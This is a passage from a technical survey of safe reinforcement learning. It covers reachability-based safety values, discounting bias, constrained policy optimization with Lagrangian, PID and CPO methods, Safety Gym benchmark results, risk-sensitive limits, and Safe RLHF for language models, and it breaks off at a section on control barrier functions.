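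When states are continuous, a neural network replaces the table. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so Hsu and colleagues use one network to choose the best next action and a second, separately stored copy to score it. This matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning because a safety value that is too high can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable.

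Fisac and colleagues compared their Q-learning results with analytic and numerical solutions, and the comparison supported their formulation. They also learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Eighteen variables are far too many for a grid, so nobody could check the largest of these sets against a numerical solution.

The convergence theorems don't cover the networks either. Hsu and colleagues prove convergence for a closely related update with a finite table, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. That includes actions that end in a crash, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent can learn with few failures.

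### Doomed states with positive values

The discount has a price, which a very simple example shows. A doomed car moves one unit closer to the wall at each step whatever it does. Its margin is n at distance n and −1 at the crash, so its true safety value is −1 at every distance. The discounted equation gives V(n) = (1 − γ)n + γV(n − 1) until the value exceeds the margin, which never happens here:

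| Distance | True value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.95 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.91 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.86 |
| 5 | −1 | +0.72 | −0.80 |

With γ = 0.9, the equation wrongly labels the car safe from distance 4 onwards. With γ = 0.99, the first error is at distance 14, and with γ = 0.999 it is at 44. Each time γ gets ten times closer to 1, the first error moves only about three times further away.

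These are exact solutions, so a better network or more data wouldn't remove the errors. The discounted value is never below the true one, because ending an episode early can only cut out bad moments. Every safe state is therefore still labeled safe, but so are some doomed states.

The car that brakes at 5 m/s² shows how much this can matter. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop. Suppose that it makes ten decisions per second, and that the margin keeps falling past the wall as in the first section. The discounted equation then puts the boundary of the safe set at these distances:

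| γ | Shortest distance labeled safe at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.8 m |
| 0.99 | 35.0 m |
| 0.999 | 39.5 m |
| No discount | 40 m |

With γ = 0.9, the equation gives the car a value of about +16 at 30 m, two seconds before it hits the wall. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a time step. Using γ = 0.99 at a hundred decisions per second discounts each second about as much as using γ = 0.9 at ten, so making the controller faster without raising γ moves the boundary dangerously close to the wall.

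The designer can compensate by requiring a value somewhat above zero, but no single threshold fits every state. With γ = 0.99, the car needs a threshold of about 5 m at 20 m/s but only 0.7 m at 10 m/s. With the 5 m threshold, the car at 10 m/s has to stay more than 14 m from the wall, although it can stop in 10 m.

The other remedy is to raise γ gradually toward 1 during training, called annealing. Starting with a high γ would be slow. The guaranteed bound on the error halves about every 7 passes over the states when γ = 0.9, but only about every 6,900 passes when γ = 0.9999. An agent that starts with a low γ gets a rough answer quickly, and each later value of γ starts from an answer that is already close. Hsu and colleagues found that their networks approximated the tabular results well as long as γ rose slowly.

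Annealing doesn't remove the trade-off. If each update is off by up to ε, the final values can be off by up to ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, an error of 1 cm per update grows to 1 m with γ = 0.99 and to 100 m with γ = 0.9999. A designer therefore can't just choose the highest γ that the software allows, and at γ = 1 the equation has many solutions again.

### Requiring the agent to arrive somewhere

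The discount is optimistic because an episode that ends early counts as an escape. Hsu and colleagues study *reach-avoid* problems, in which the agent has to reach a target without entering the failure set on the way, and there the same discount errs toward caution. Let h(s) be a target margin, positive inside the target and negative outside it. With signs that make positive values good, their discounted equation is

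$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{h(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \min\left\{\, g(s),\; \max\left\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\right\}\right\}$$

The inner maximum takes the best moment at which the agent arrives, and the outer minimum cancels an arrival that comes after a failure. If the episode ends early, the first term applies. That term is positive only if the agent is already in the target, so ending early otherwise counts as not having arrived.

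In the reverse of the earlier example, an agent moves one unit closer to its target at each step, far from any obstacle. The target margin is −n at distance n and +1 on arrival. With γ = 0.9, the values at distances 1 to 4 are +0.80, +0.52, +0.17 and −0.25. The negative value at distance 4 indicates that the agent won't reach the target, although it certainly would.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set lies inside the true reach-avoid set for every γ below 1 and grows as γ rises. Under mild conditions, it approaches the true set as γ goes to 1. The guarantee holds only for exact solutions, and their networks misclassified some failing states as successful.

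A state can belong to the reach-avoid set even if the agent is bound to fail after it reaches the target. But if the designer can name a target where the agent can certainly remain safe, reaching it is enough. For the car, the target could be a standstill short of the wall. The reach-avoid equation would then give a cautious version of the safe set, but the designer has to know such a target beforehand. One is harder to find for a walking robot, which may not have a resting position that it can hold reliably.

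### Dropping the discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, argue that even a thresholded discounted set may fail to be safe forever, because an approximately safe set need not contain any way of staying inside it. They remove the discount and replace the graded margin with a yes/no label. Let i(s) be 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and let b(s,a) be 1 if taking action a in state s makes failure unavoidable. The *binary Bellman equation* is

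$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1-i(s)) \min_{a'} b(s',a')$$

An action is unsafe if the agent is already in the failure set or if every action in the next state is unsafe. This definition resembles the marking rule in the previous section, but it applies to continuous states, with deterministic dynamics and a finite list of actions.

The equation again has several solutions. One, which Castellano and colleagues call spurious, labels everything unsafe. They prove that in every other solution, the states labeled safe form a set in which the agent can remain forever without failing. This is because each state labeled safe must have an action that leads to another state labeled safe, and no state in the failure set can be labeled safe. They also prove that no state outside the set can reach it, since an action that led into the set would itself be labeled safe.

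A solution to the binary equation can still leave out part of the true safe set. If the car can't reverse, one valid solution treats the wall as if it stood 50 m closer to the car. A car parked 30 m from the real wall is then labeled unsafe, as is every state it can reach, so the labels still satisfy the equation. An exact solution can therefore make the car overcautious, but it never labels an unsafe state as safe.

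To keep the network away from the spurious solution, the designer supplies some state-action pairs that are known to be safe, for example close to a resting point. The agent then collects data by choosing at random among the actions the network currently classifies as safe. It uses the equation to label the collected transitions, keeps those labeled unsafe, and trains the network on them together with the known safe pairs. Since training changes the network, the agent recomputes the labels and trains again until the network's outputs match all of them. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the learned set, because the theorem requires the equation to hold in every state and this procedure checks only the collected data.

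Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with two state variables and five possible torques. Over 10,000 training episodes, their method failed substantially less often than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. Some of the advantage may come from the known safe pairs rather than from the equation. The test is also weak evidence about larger systems, where the network must infer labels for far more states that the agent never visits.

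### Discounting without changing the sign

Giving up the discount means giving up the guarantee that updating converges to one answer. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, found a way to keep both that guarantee and the exact safe set. They multiply each future margin by a discount before taking the worst one, instead of mixing the present margin with the future. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign, so a future crash remains negative however far away it is. They develop the theory for reaching a target and note that it carries over to avoiding a failure set. For the latter, a one-step version of the equation is

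$$V(s) = \min\left\{\, g(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s') \,\right\}$$

For the doomed car with γ = 0.9, the values at distances 1 to 4 are −0.90, −0.81, −0.73 and −0.66, and stay negative at every distance. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their operator is a contraction and that its only solution is the discounted value function from reachability theory. The sign of this function identifies the reachable set exactly. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also preserves the exact set, but starts from a cost that accumulates along the path.

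The exact sign of the value may be hard to use in practice. Over an infinite horizon, the definition gives every safe state a value of 0. The parked car at 30 m must satisfy V = min{30, 0.9V}, and only V = 0 does. A doomed car at distance 50 has a value of about −0.005, so a small network error could hide the difference between the two cars. A positive threshold wouldn't help, because it would reject every safe state too. The finite-horizon version keeps positive values for safe states, although these shrink as the horizon grows.

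El-Hajj and colleagues tested the operator with neural networks on two small problems, using a discount of about 0.95 per step. The first was a *double integrator*, an object on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. The second was a *Dubins car*, which moves at constant speed, can only steer, and had to avoid a circular region. The learned values closely matched a numerical solution in both problems. The car's learned boundary also matched the undiscounted one well. Only the car problem tested the boundary, because the double integrator can reach its target from anywhere given unlimited time.

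These tests were not model-free, because they used known equations to simulate every possible control from each sampled state. An agent could use observed steps instead, but El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether the updates converge when a neural network stores the values. Their result removes the bias from the discount but not the errors from approximation.

### Earning reward inside the safe set

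A safety value only says where the agent may go, and an agent that maximized nothing else would probably stay parked. In *reachability-constrained reinforcement learning*, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, the agent maximizes reward in the states it can keep safe and maximizes safety everywhere else. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π and V^π(s) for the worst margin if the agent follows π from state s. The problem is then to

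$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(s) \ge 0 \text{ for every } s \text{ in the safe set}$$

while in the remaining states the agent maximizes V^π(s).

At 60 m and 20 m/s, the car can accelerate, coast or brake, whichever earns the most reward, as long as it can still stop afterwards. At 30 m, the reward no longer matters and the car brakes fully. It still hits the wall, but at 10 m/s instead of 20. Maximizing safety outside the learned set is more useful when the set is too small, because some states outside it are then recoverable. It also helps with failures the agent can end, such as exceeding a speed limit.

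This constraint applies to each state separately, so good behavior in one state can't offset a collision in another, as it could under a limit on expected total cost. It also measures safety under the agent's current policy. For the agent that brakes at half strength, the safe set at 20 m/s starts 80 m from the wall. As the agent learns to brake harder, the set expands toward the true boundary at 40 m, and the agent can earn reward in more states.

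In a random system, averaging safety values over next states can make a dangerous action look safe. If an action leads to a safety value of +30 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is +26.9, even though the action leads to a failure one time in ten. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) addresses stochastic environments by estimating how likely the policy is ever to cause a violation. The agent also maximizes reward in states where it can avoid violations, and from other states it tries to return to those states with as little harm as possible.

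### One value for safety and reward

The methods above learn a value for reward and another for safety, and combine them when they train the policy. Alternatively, a separate filter can override unsafe actions, but the controller may then jitter at the boundary if the task policy keeps trying to cross it. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put both objectives into a single *joint value*. Leaving out the adversarial disturbances that they also allow, it satisfies

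$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\left\{\, r + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],\; Q^{\text{safe}}_{\pi}(s,a) \right\}$$

Here r is the reward and Q^safe is the discounted safety value of the current policy, learned at the same time. The safety value acts as a cap on future reward. When the margin and the cap are high enough not to matter, the terms add up to r + γE[max Q(s′,a′)], as in the ordinary Bellman equation for rewards. The cap applies to everything after the first term, so the joint value can't exceed (1 − γ)r plus γ times the cap. A strongly negative safety value therefore keeps the joint value negative, however large the future reward.

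The designer multiplies the margins by a large factor K so that the cap rarely binds in safe states. Suppose K = 1,000, each step earns a reward of at most 1, and γ = 0.99, so total reward can't exceed 100. An action with a safety value of −5 has a cap of −5,000 and therefore a joint value of about −4,950. A safe alternative that earns a total reward of 40 has a joint value of about 40, so the agent chooses it. The designer has no separate penalty to weigh against the reward but still has to choose K.

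Learning the two values together is difficult because each depends on the other. When two actions have almost equal joint values, a tiny change can switch the policy from one to the other, and the safety value may then jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly, so that the safety value can adjust to each change of policy.

The convergence proof covers finite sets of states, actions and disturbances. It assumes that learning has already brought the joint values close enough to a set in which safe actions have nonnegative values and unsafe ones have clearly negative values. From there, learning moves the joint values closer to that set, and if K is large enough, they converge to the highest reward that any policy can earn without leaving the safe set.

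The proof also assumes that the learned safety value is clearly negative for actions that leave the safe set, but discounting can make this value too high. At 41 m and 20 m/s, the car can still stop. If it coasts for one step, it reaches 39 m and can no longer stop in time. The safety value of coasting should therefore be negative, but with γ = 0.99 and full braking afterwards, it is about +4.4. In a finite system without randomness, a γ close enough to 1 would make the value negative for all states where failure is unavoidable. But when outcomes are random, the agent has to average over them, and the average safety margin can be large despite a small chance of failure.

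The required K can also be very large. It is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)δ), where δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, among the safe policies. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires K = 1,010. At the boundary of a continuous safe set, such as 40 m at 20 m/s, δ is zero and no finite K is enough. Rao and colleagues prove that the lost reward can still shrink to zero as K grows, provided that requiring a tiny safety margin reduces the reward only by a tiny amount. In practice they set K as high as they can without making training unstable.

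The experiments tested JointSAC, a neural version, in 11 simulated environments, mostly walking and running robots with a speed limit, while an adversary tried to make the robots fail. Five agents were trained in each environment and run 300 times each. The average safety cost per run rounded to 0.00 in seven environments and was highest, at 0.03, for a one-legged hopping robot. The hopping robot's total cost was about 45 over 1,500 runs, so the theorem's guarantee of safety at all times doesn't hold for the neural version.

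JointSAC also earned more reward than a conventional safety filter in 10 of the 11 environments. For the hopping robot, JointSAC earned 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170, although the filter had zero cost. On the remaining task, balancing a pole, both earned nearly the maximum of 1,000. Some methods that limit expected cost earned more than JointSAC but were less safe. For example, PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,963 on a two-legged walking task with an average cost of 0.25, while JointSAC earned 2,870 with zero cost. The agents in these experiments had access to the system's full state and a continuous safety margin, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that both are often hard to obtain outside a simulator.

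## Limiting expected harm while the policy is being optimized

PPO-Lagrangian, which earned more reward than JointSAC on the two-legged walking task but was less safe, belongs to an older family of methods. These methods limit the expected total cost, as in the theorems on zero violation, rather than identifying the states from which the agent can stay safe. The cost is usually 1 for each harmful step and 0 for every other step. These methods remain the usual baselines in this field, although a feasibility-based method described in a later section does better on the same kind of task.

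In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent's task is to

$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost, and d the limit. The agent needs only a damage signal, with no graded margin and no model.

The designer could instead subtract from the reward a fixed penalty for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a designer can't check before training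 which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. A constraint lets the designer choose the limit on cost and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price λ on cost, called the multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

The agent alternates between two steps. It improves its policy a little at the current price, and then it changes the price according to how far the measured cost is from the limit:

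$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + K\,(J_C - d)\}$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and K = 0.02. At each policy update, learning to drive faster raises the cost by 10 and the penalty lowers it by 10λ, so a multiplier of λ = 1 would hold the cost steady. The multiplier starts at 0.

| Update | Cost of the current policy | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35.0 | 0.20 |
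| 4 | 43.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 47.4 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 42.8 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 25.6 | 0.01 |
| 17 | 35.5 | 0.22 |

The multiplier stays at zero until the cost exceeds the limit of 25, then takes three updates to reach 1. It keeps growing while the cost is too high, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The agent then becomes far too cautious and the multiplier shrinks. By update 16, the cost is over the limit again with almost no penalty in place.

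A higher starting multiplier helps at first. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) reports that in a simulated navigation task, 27% of the policies during training met the limit when the multiplier started at 0, and 85% did when it started at 4. But the agent may later learn a behavior that requires a higher multiplier. In an experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

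Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The standard update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to oscillate. They added a term for the present error and one for the recent rise in cost:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D\,\max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\}$$

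Here I is the running sum of errors, which can't fall below zero. With K_I = 0.02, K_P = 0.05 and K_D = 0, the cost in the example peaks at 38 instead of 47.4 and then settles near 25. Seven policies in a row still exceed the limit before the cost settles. The K_D term can act earlier, because it responds to a rising cost even below the limit. With K_D = 0.1, a rise from 5 to 15 would bring the multiplier to 0.5.

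In simulated robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that the present-error term damped the oscillations over a wide range of settings and the rise term could remove the overshoot. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues avoid carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts the cost of the next policy before adopting it. One update works as follows:

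1. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens.
2. It estimates the policy's cost, the gradient g of the reward and the gradient b of the cost. The gradients describe how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the two totals.
3. It looks for the parameter change that raises the predicted reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. The change must also stay inside a *trust region*, which means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action choices is at most δ.
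4. It checks the proposed change on the recorded data and shortens it if the estimates violate either condition.
5. If no change inside the trust region can meet the limit, the agent ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2, and the cost limit is 25. The reward gradient is (1, 1), the cost gradient is (10, 0), and the present cost is 24. Without the constraint, the best step is about (0.14, 0.14), which would bring the cost to 25.4. CPO instead chooses about (0.10, 0.17), which has a predicted cost of 25 and gains almost as much reward. If the present cost were 28, even the step that lowers the cost most, (−0.2, 0), would leave it at 26. The agent would take that step anyway and could get back to the limit at the next update.

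The prediction can be wrong because the agent makes it from states that the old policy visited. A car that starts to brake slightly later will reach states closer to the wall, where the old policy never went and where the cost may be much higher. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the agent could solve the problem in step 3 exactly, the next policy would satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

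The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's action choice can change the expected cost in the worst state, if the agent follows the old policy afterwards. The proof shows that using the old states causes an error of at most 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities. When the divergence is δ, this distance is at most √(δ/2), and substituting this into the error bound gives the formula.

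With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out. The same is true with γ = 0.9, where the allowed excess is about 12.7 and the largest possible total is 10. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 would require δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹, about two million times smaller, and the agent would then hardly learn anything.

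In practice ε may be well below 1 when the policy changes little. But the trust region limits only the average change over the states the agent visits, so the policy may still change a lot in a state the agent rarely visits.

The excess that the bound permits shrinks with δ, which is why the step size matters. The bound also applies to every update, whereas the usual theory of Lagrangian methods covers only the final policy. But it limits an expected total over many episodes, so even a tight version would be little help in predicting whether a particular car hits a wall. The practical algorithm also approximates the exact problem and estimates the gradients from samples.

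In the original experiments with simulated robots, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline often overshot or undershot it. Most of these runs used a stricter cost, which added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. The agent trained the predictor as it learned, and the predictions gave some warning before harm occurred. CPO also came close to meeting its limit without the predictor.

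### The Safety Gym results

This ranking reversed on harder tasks. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who had also developed CPO, compared the algorithms on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of 18 simulated tasks with constraints. A point-shaped robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes every episode, so the agent can't memorize a route. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit on expected cost per episode was 25.

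The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard unconstrained algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends.

| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
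| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO's final policies still had 59% of the excess cost of an agent that ignored safety. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and note that their result contradicts the earlier paper. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor of unsafe states. They also tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

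The Lagrangian methods mostly met the limit but lost much of the reward. On the tasks with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned 0% of the unconstrained reward and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%. A robot that makes so little progress can easily avoid hazards, so meeting the limit on these tasks isn't much evidence that it has learned to move safely.

The limit also allows a lot of harm. An expected cost of 25 per 1,000 steps means 2.5% of steps may be harmful. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so an agent that met the limit exactly throughout training would accumulate 250,000 harmful steps. Ray and colleagues point out that model-free methods that discard old experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them, so they recommend looking at methods that use memory or a model.

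### Projections, penalties and reshaped trust regions

Several later methods keep the same constrained problem and change how the agent solves it:

- Projection methods, such as projection-based CPO (PCPO), first take a step that improves reward. They then move the result to a nearby policy that meets the limit.
- First-order methods avoid CPO's expensive calculations with second derivatives. FOCOPS, for example, finds the best action probabilities without regard to the network that must represent them, and then fits the network to those probabilities.
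- Variational methods treat policy improvement as a problem of statistical inference. Constrained variational policy optimization computes an ideal distribution over actions that meets the limit, and then trains the policy to imitate it.
- Penalty methods add a fixed function of the cost to the training objective, so that there is no multiplier to learn. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier that grows steeply near the limit, and P3O charges in proportion to any excess.

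The barrier idea also works inside the trust region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, measure the distance between two policies by the usual divergence plus a term that depends on the cost margin, the room left below the limit. If m is the present margin and x is the predicted rise in cost, the logarithmic version of that term is

$$\log\frac{m}{m-x} - \frac{x}{m}$$

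The new term goes to infinity as the cost increase x approaches the remaining margin m, so a trust region of any finite size contains only policies within the limit. With a weight of 1 on this term and δ = 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining margin. For example, an agent with a cost of 20 and a limit of 25 could reach a cost of about 20.7 in its next update. The permitted increase shrinks as the agent gets closer to the limit. In CPO, the cost constraint has no effect on an update until the proposed step reaches the limit.

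With exact values and a safe starting policy, this method would never violate the limit. The practical version, C-TRPO, has to estimate both the current cost and the rise, so the policy can still leave the safe set. When that happens, C-TRPO only reduces cost until it is below 80% of the limit, which keeps the policy from staying right at the limit. In the experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used a different barrier function that had worked better for them.

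C-TRPO was compared with nine earlier algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with five agents trained per task for 10 million steps each. *Cost regret* is the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit, summed over all training updates. Updates below the limit don't offset those above it. Each cell below gives the final reward, then the cost regret.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
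| Ant with a speed limit | 3,107 / 1,324 | 3,099 / 244 | 3,123 / 11 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 2,824 / 1,142 | 2,834 / 105 | 3,020 / 228 |
| Racecar driving in a circle | 29.8 / 2,247 | 30.3 / 1,466 | 0.9 / 1,368 |
| Point robot reaching goals | 20.4 / 2,532 | 20.9 / 2,460 | 5.7 / 1,215 |
| Car pressing buttons | 1.1 / 6,067 | 1.0 / 6,300 | 0.2 / 12,134 |

C-TRPO cut the regret by 80–90% on the first two tasks with almost no loss of reward. On the last two, where the agent must navigate around hazards, its regret was about the same as CPO's. The penalty method P3O did very well on the speed-limit tasks but earned little reward on the others. On the half-cheetah, PCPO reduced the regret to 81, but its reward was 1,228, less than half of CPO's.

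These methods seem to reduce violations substantially when harm depends on something the agent directly controls, such as its own speed. They have helped less so far when the agent has to recognize a danger in its surroundings. A better update rule can't make up for poor estimates of the cost, and Milosevic and colleagues say C-TRPO's performance depends closely on how accurate those estimates are.

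Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, return to penalties. They argue that existing penalty methods act only after a violation, which is true of P3O but not really of a logarithmic barrier. Their algorithm, IP3O, starts to reward caution before the agent reaches the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is η times

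$$\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With α = 1, the pressure to reduce cost is at full strength when the cost equals the limit. It falls to 37% of that strength when the cost is 1 below the limit, and to 5% when the cost is 3 below. An agent that is already very safe therefore gains almost nothing from becoming safer, so it can concentrate on its task.

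Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O preserves the solution of the original problem if η is at least as large as the ideal multiplier. But if η is larger, an agent exactly at the limit can still reduce its loss by becoming more cautious. With η at twice the ideal multiplier, the agent would settle roughly 0.7α below the limit. This error makes the agent more cautious than the constraint requires, and a second theorem in the paper bounds the total loss from the approximations. Hazra and colleagues report that IP3O balanced reward and safety better than eight earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

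### Checking each policy with enough episodes

Mestres and colleagues want an algorithm that a user can stop at any time and still get a policy that keeps expected harm within the limit. Like CPO, their method uses the gradient of the expected harm to make a linear prediction of the next policy's harm, but it adds a term that grows with the square of the step. If the step size is small enough, this term is at least as large as any error in the linear prediction. With exact values, updating a policy within the limit would then always produce another policy within the limit.

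The agent has only estimates, so the theorem gives the number of episodes it must run before each update. It needs more episodes when the estimates are noisier or the policy has more parameters, and fewer when the policy is further inside the limit. With enough episodes, the next policy meets the limit with any probability below 1 that the designer chooses.

The experiments used a two-dimensional room with five obstacles. With 100 episodes per update, 99.96% of the new method's training policies for a simple point robot met the limit, compared with 99.88% of CPO's. The new method also earned somewhat more reward. CPO's high compliance rate suggests that its approximations work well on small problems, which fits the contrast between its original tests and Safety Gym. With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies violated the limit, and with 400 episodes none did.

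These percentages count policies whose estimated expected cost was above the limit, not collisions. Mestres and colleagues designed the cost so that a policy that meets the limit has a probability above 1 − βT of avoiding collisions throughout an episode, at least as γ approaches 1. T is the length of an episode and β is a number the designer chooses. For the point robot, β = 0.01 and T = 50, so a policy that counts as safe could still collide in almost half of its episodes. For a second robot, which had to steer, β = 0.05 and the formula gives −1.5, which guarantees nothing. The robots may have collided far less often than these bounds allow.

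At 400 episodes per update, the 1,500 updates in the point robot's main experiment would take 600,000 episodes.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a delivery car can take a slow route that never leads to a crash or a faster one that earns more reward but leads to a crash once in 1,000 trips. The designer assigns a crash a cost of 1,000 and limits the expected cost to 1 per trip. The fast route's expected cost is exactly 1, so the best policy takes it every time. Over 100,000 trips, the company can expect about 100 crashes, even though the policy meets its constraint. A car that lightly scratched its bumper on every trip, at a cost of 1 per scratch, would have the same expected cost.

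Doubling the cost of a crash doesn't solve the problem, because the car can still take the fast route on every second trip. The agent also has trouble measuring such a cost. If it runs 100 trips between updates, then about 90% of the time it sees no crash and estimates the cost as zero. When it does see one, the estimate jumps to 10, ten times the limit. A multiplier based on these estimates will fall for many updates and then jump too high.

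Measured costs in simulations are also very uneven. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the costs of several algorithms while they trained on a Safety Gym task in which a car has to reach a goal:

| Algorithm | Mean cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
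| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had a lower mean cost than CPO but a worse 99% figure, so ranking the two by mean cost would hide the PID version's worse results in severe episodes.

The designer could limit the probability of a bad episode instead of the average cost. For the delivery car, the limit could be a 0.01% chance that a trip's cost reaches 100, which would allow the fast route on at most one trip in ten. Ray and colleagues also list limits on the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. Among the worst 1% of trips, the average cost is 100 for the fast route and 1 for the policy that scratches the car's bumper. CVaR separates the two policies, but the agent still has to see some crashes to estimate it.

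*Saute RL* instead adds the unspent part of the episode's cost budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. It aims to keep the agent within the budget in every episode, not just on average. In the comparison above, *Saute RL*'s task score was within about 4% of CPO's.

A third option is to set a separate limit in each state. If this limit covers only the immediate cost, the car can obey it until a crash is unavoidable. The reachability constraint in the previous section avoids this problem because it also covers future margins.

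### When the cost is a score for harmful text

Designers don't have to write the cost function by hand. Ray and colleagues suggested learning it from human data, with the same techniques used to learn rewards. They expected a rule such as "don't hit people" to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward. They were responding to the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the cost.

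Dai, Pan and colleagues took this approach with language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a scoring model on people's judgments and then train the language model to score well. In Safe RLHF, people judge separately how helpful and how harmful each response is. One scoring model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgments, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness judgments. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The language model is then trained to maximize the expected reward, while a Lagrange multiplier pushes the expected cost below a limit.

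Failures during this training do little harm, because harmful responses go to a scoring model and no user has to read them. However, the limit applies to the average score over the training prompts, and since harmless answers can score below zero, they can offset harmful ones. If nine answers score −4 and the tenth scores +30, the average is −0.6, which satisfies a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it safety compensation. Their method, rectified policy optimization, penalizes a violation on each prompt separately, much like the limits for each state.

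Even a limit on every prompt constrains only the cost model's score. If the cost model gives too low a score to a kind of harmful text that its human judges never saw, the language model can produce that text without breaking the constraint. Training may even encourage this if the reward model rates such answers as helpful.

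## Learning a barrier function and filtering actions with it

A limit on expected cost shapes the policy during training, but it doesn't check individual actions once the policy is in use. A *safety filter* checks each action before it reaches the machine and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set. The test it applies to each action usually comes from a *control barrier function*.

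### A limit on how fast safety may shrink

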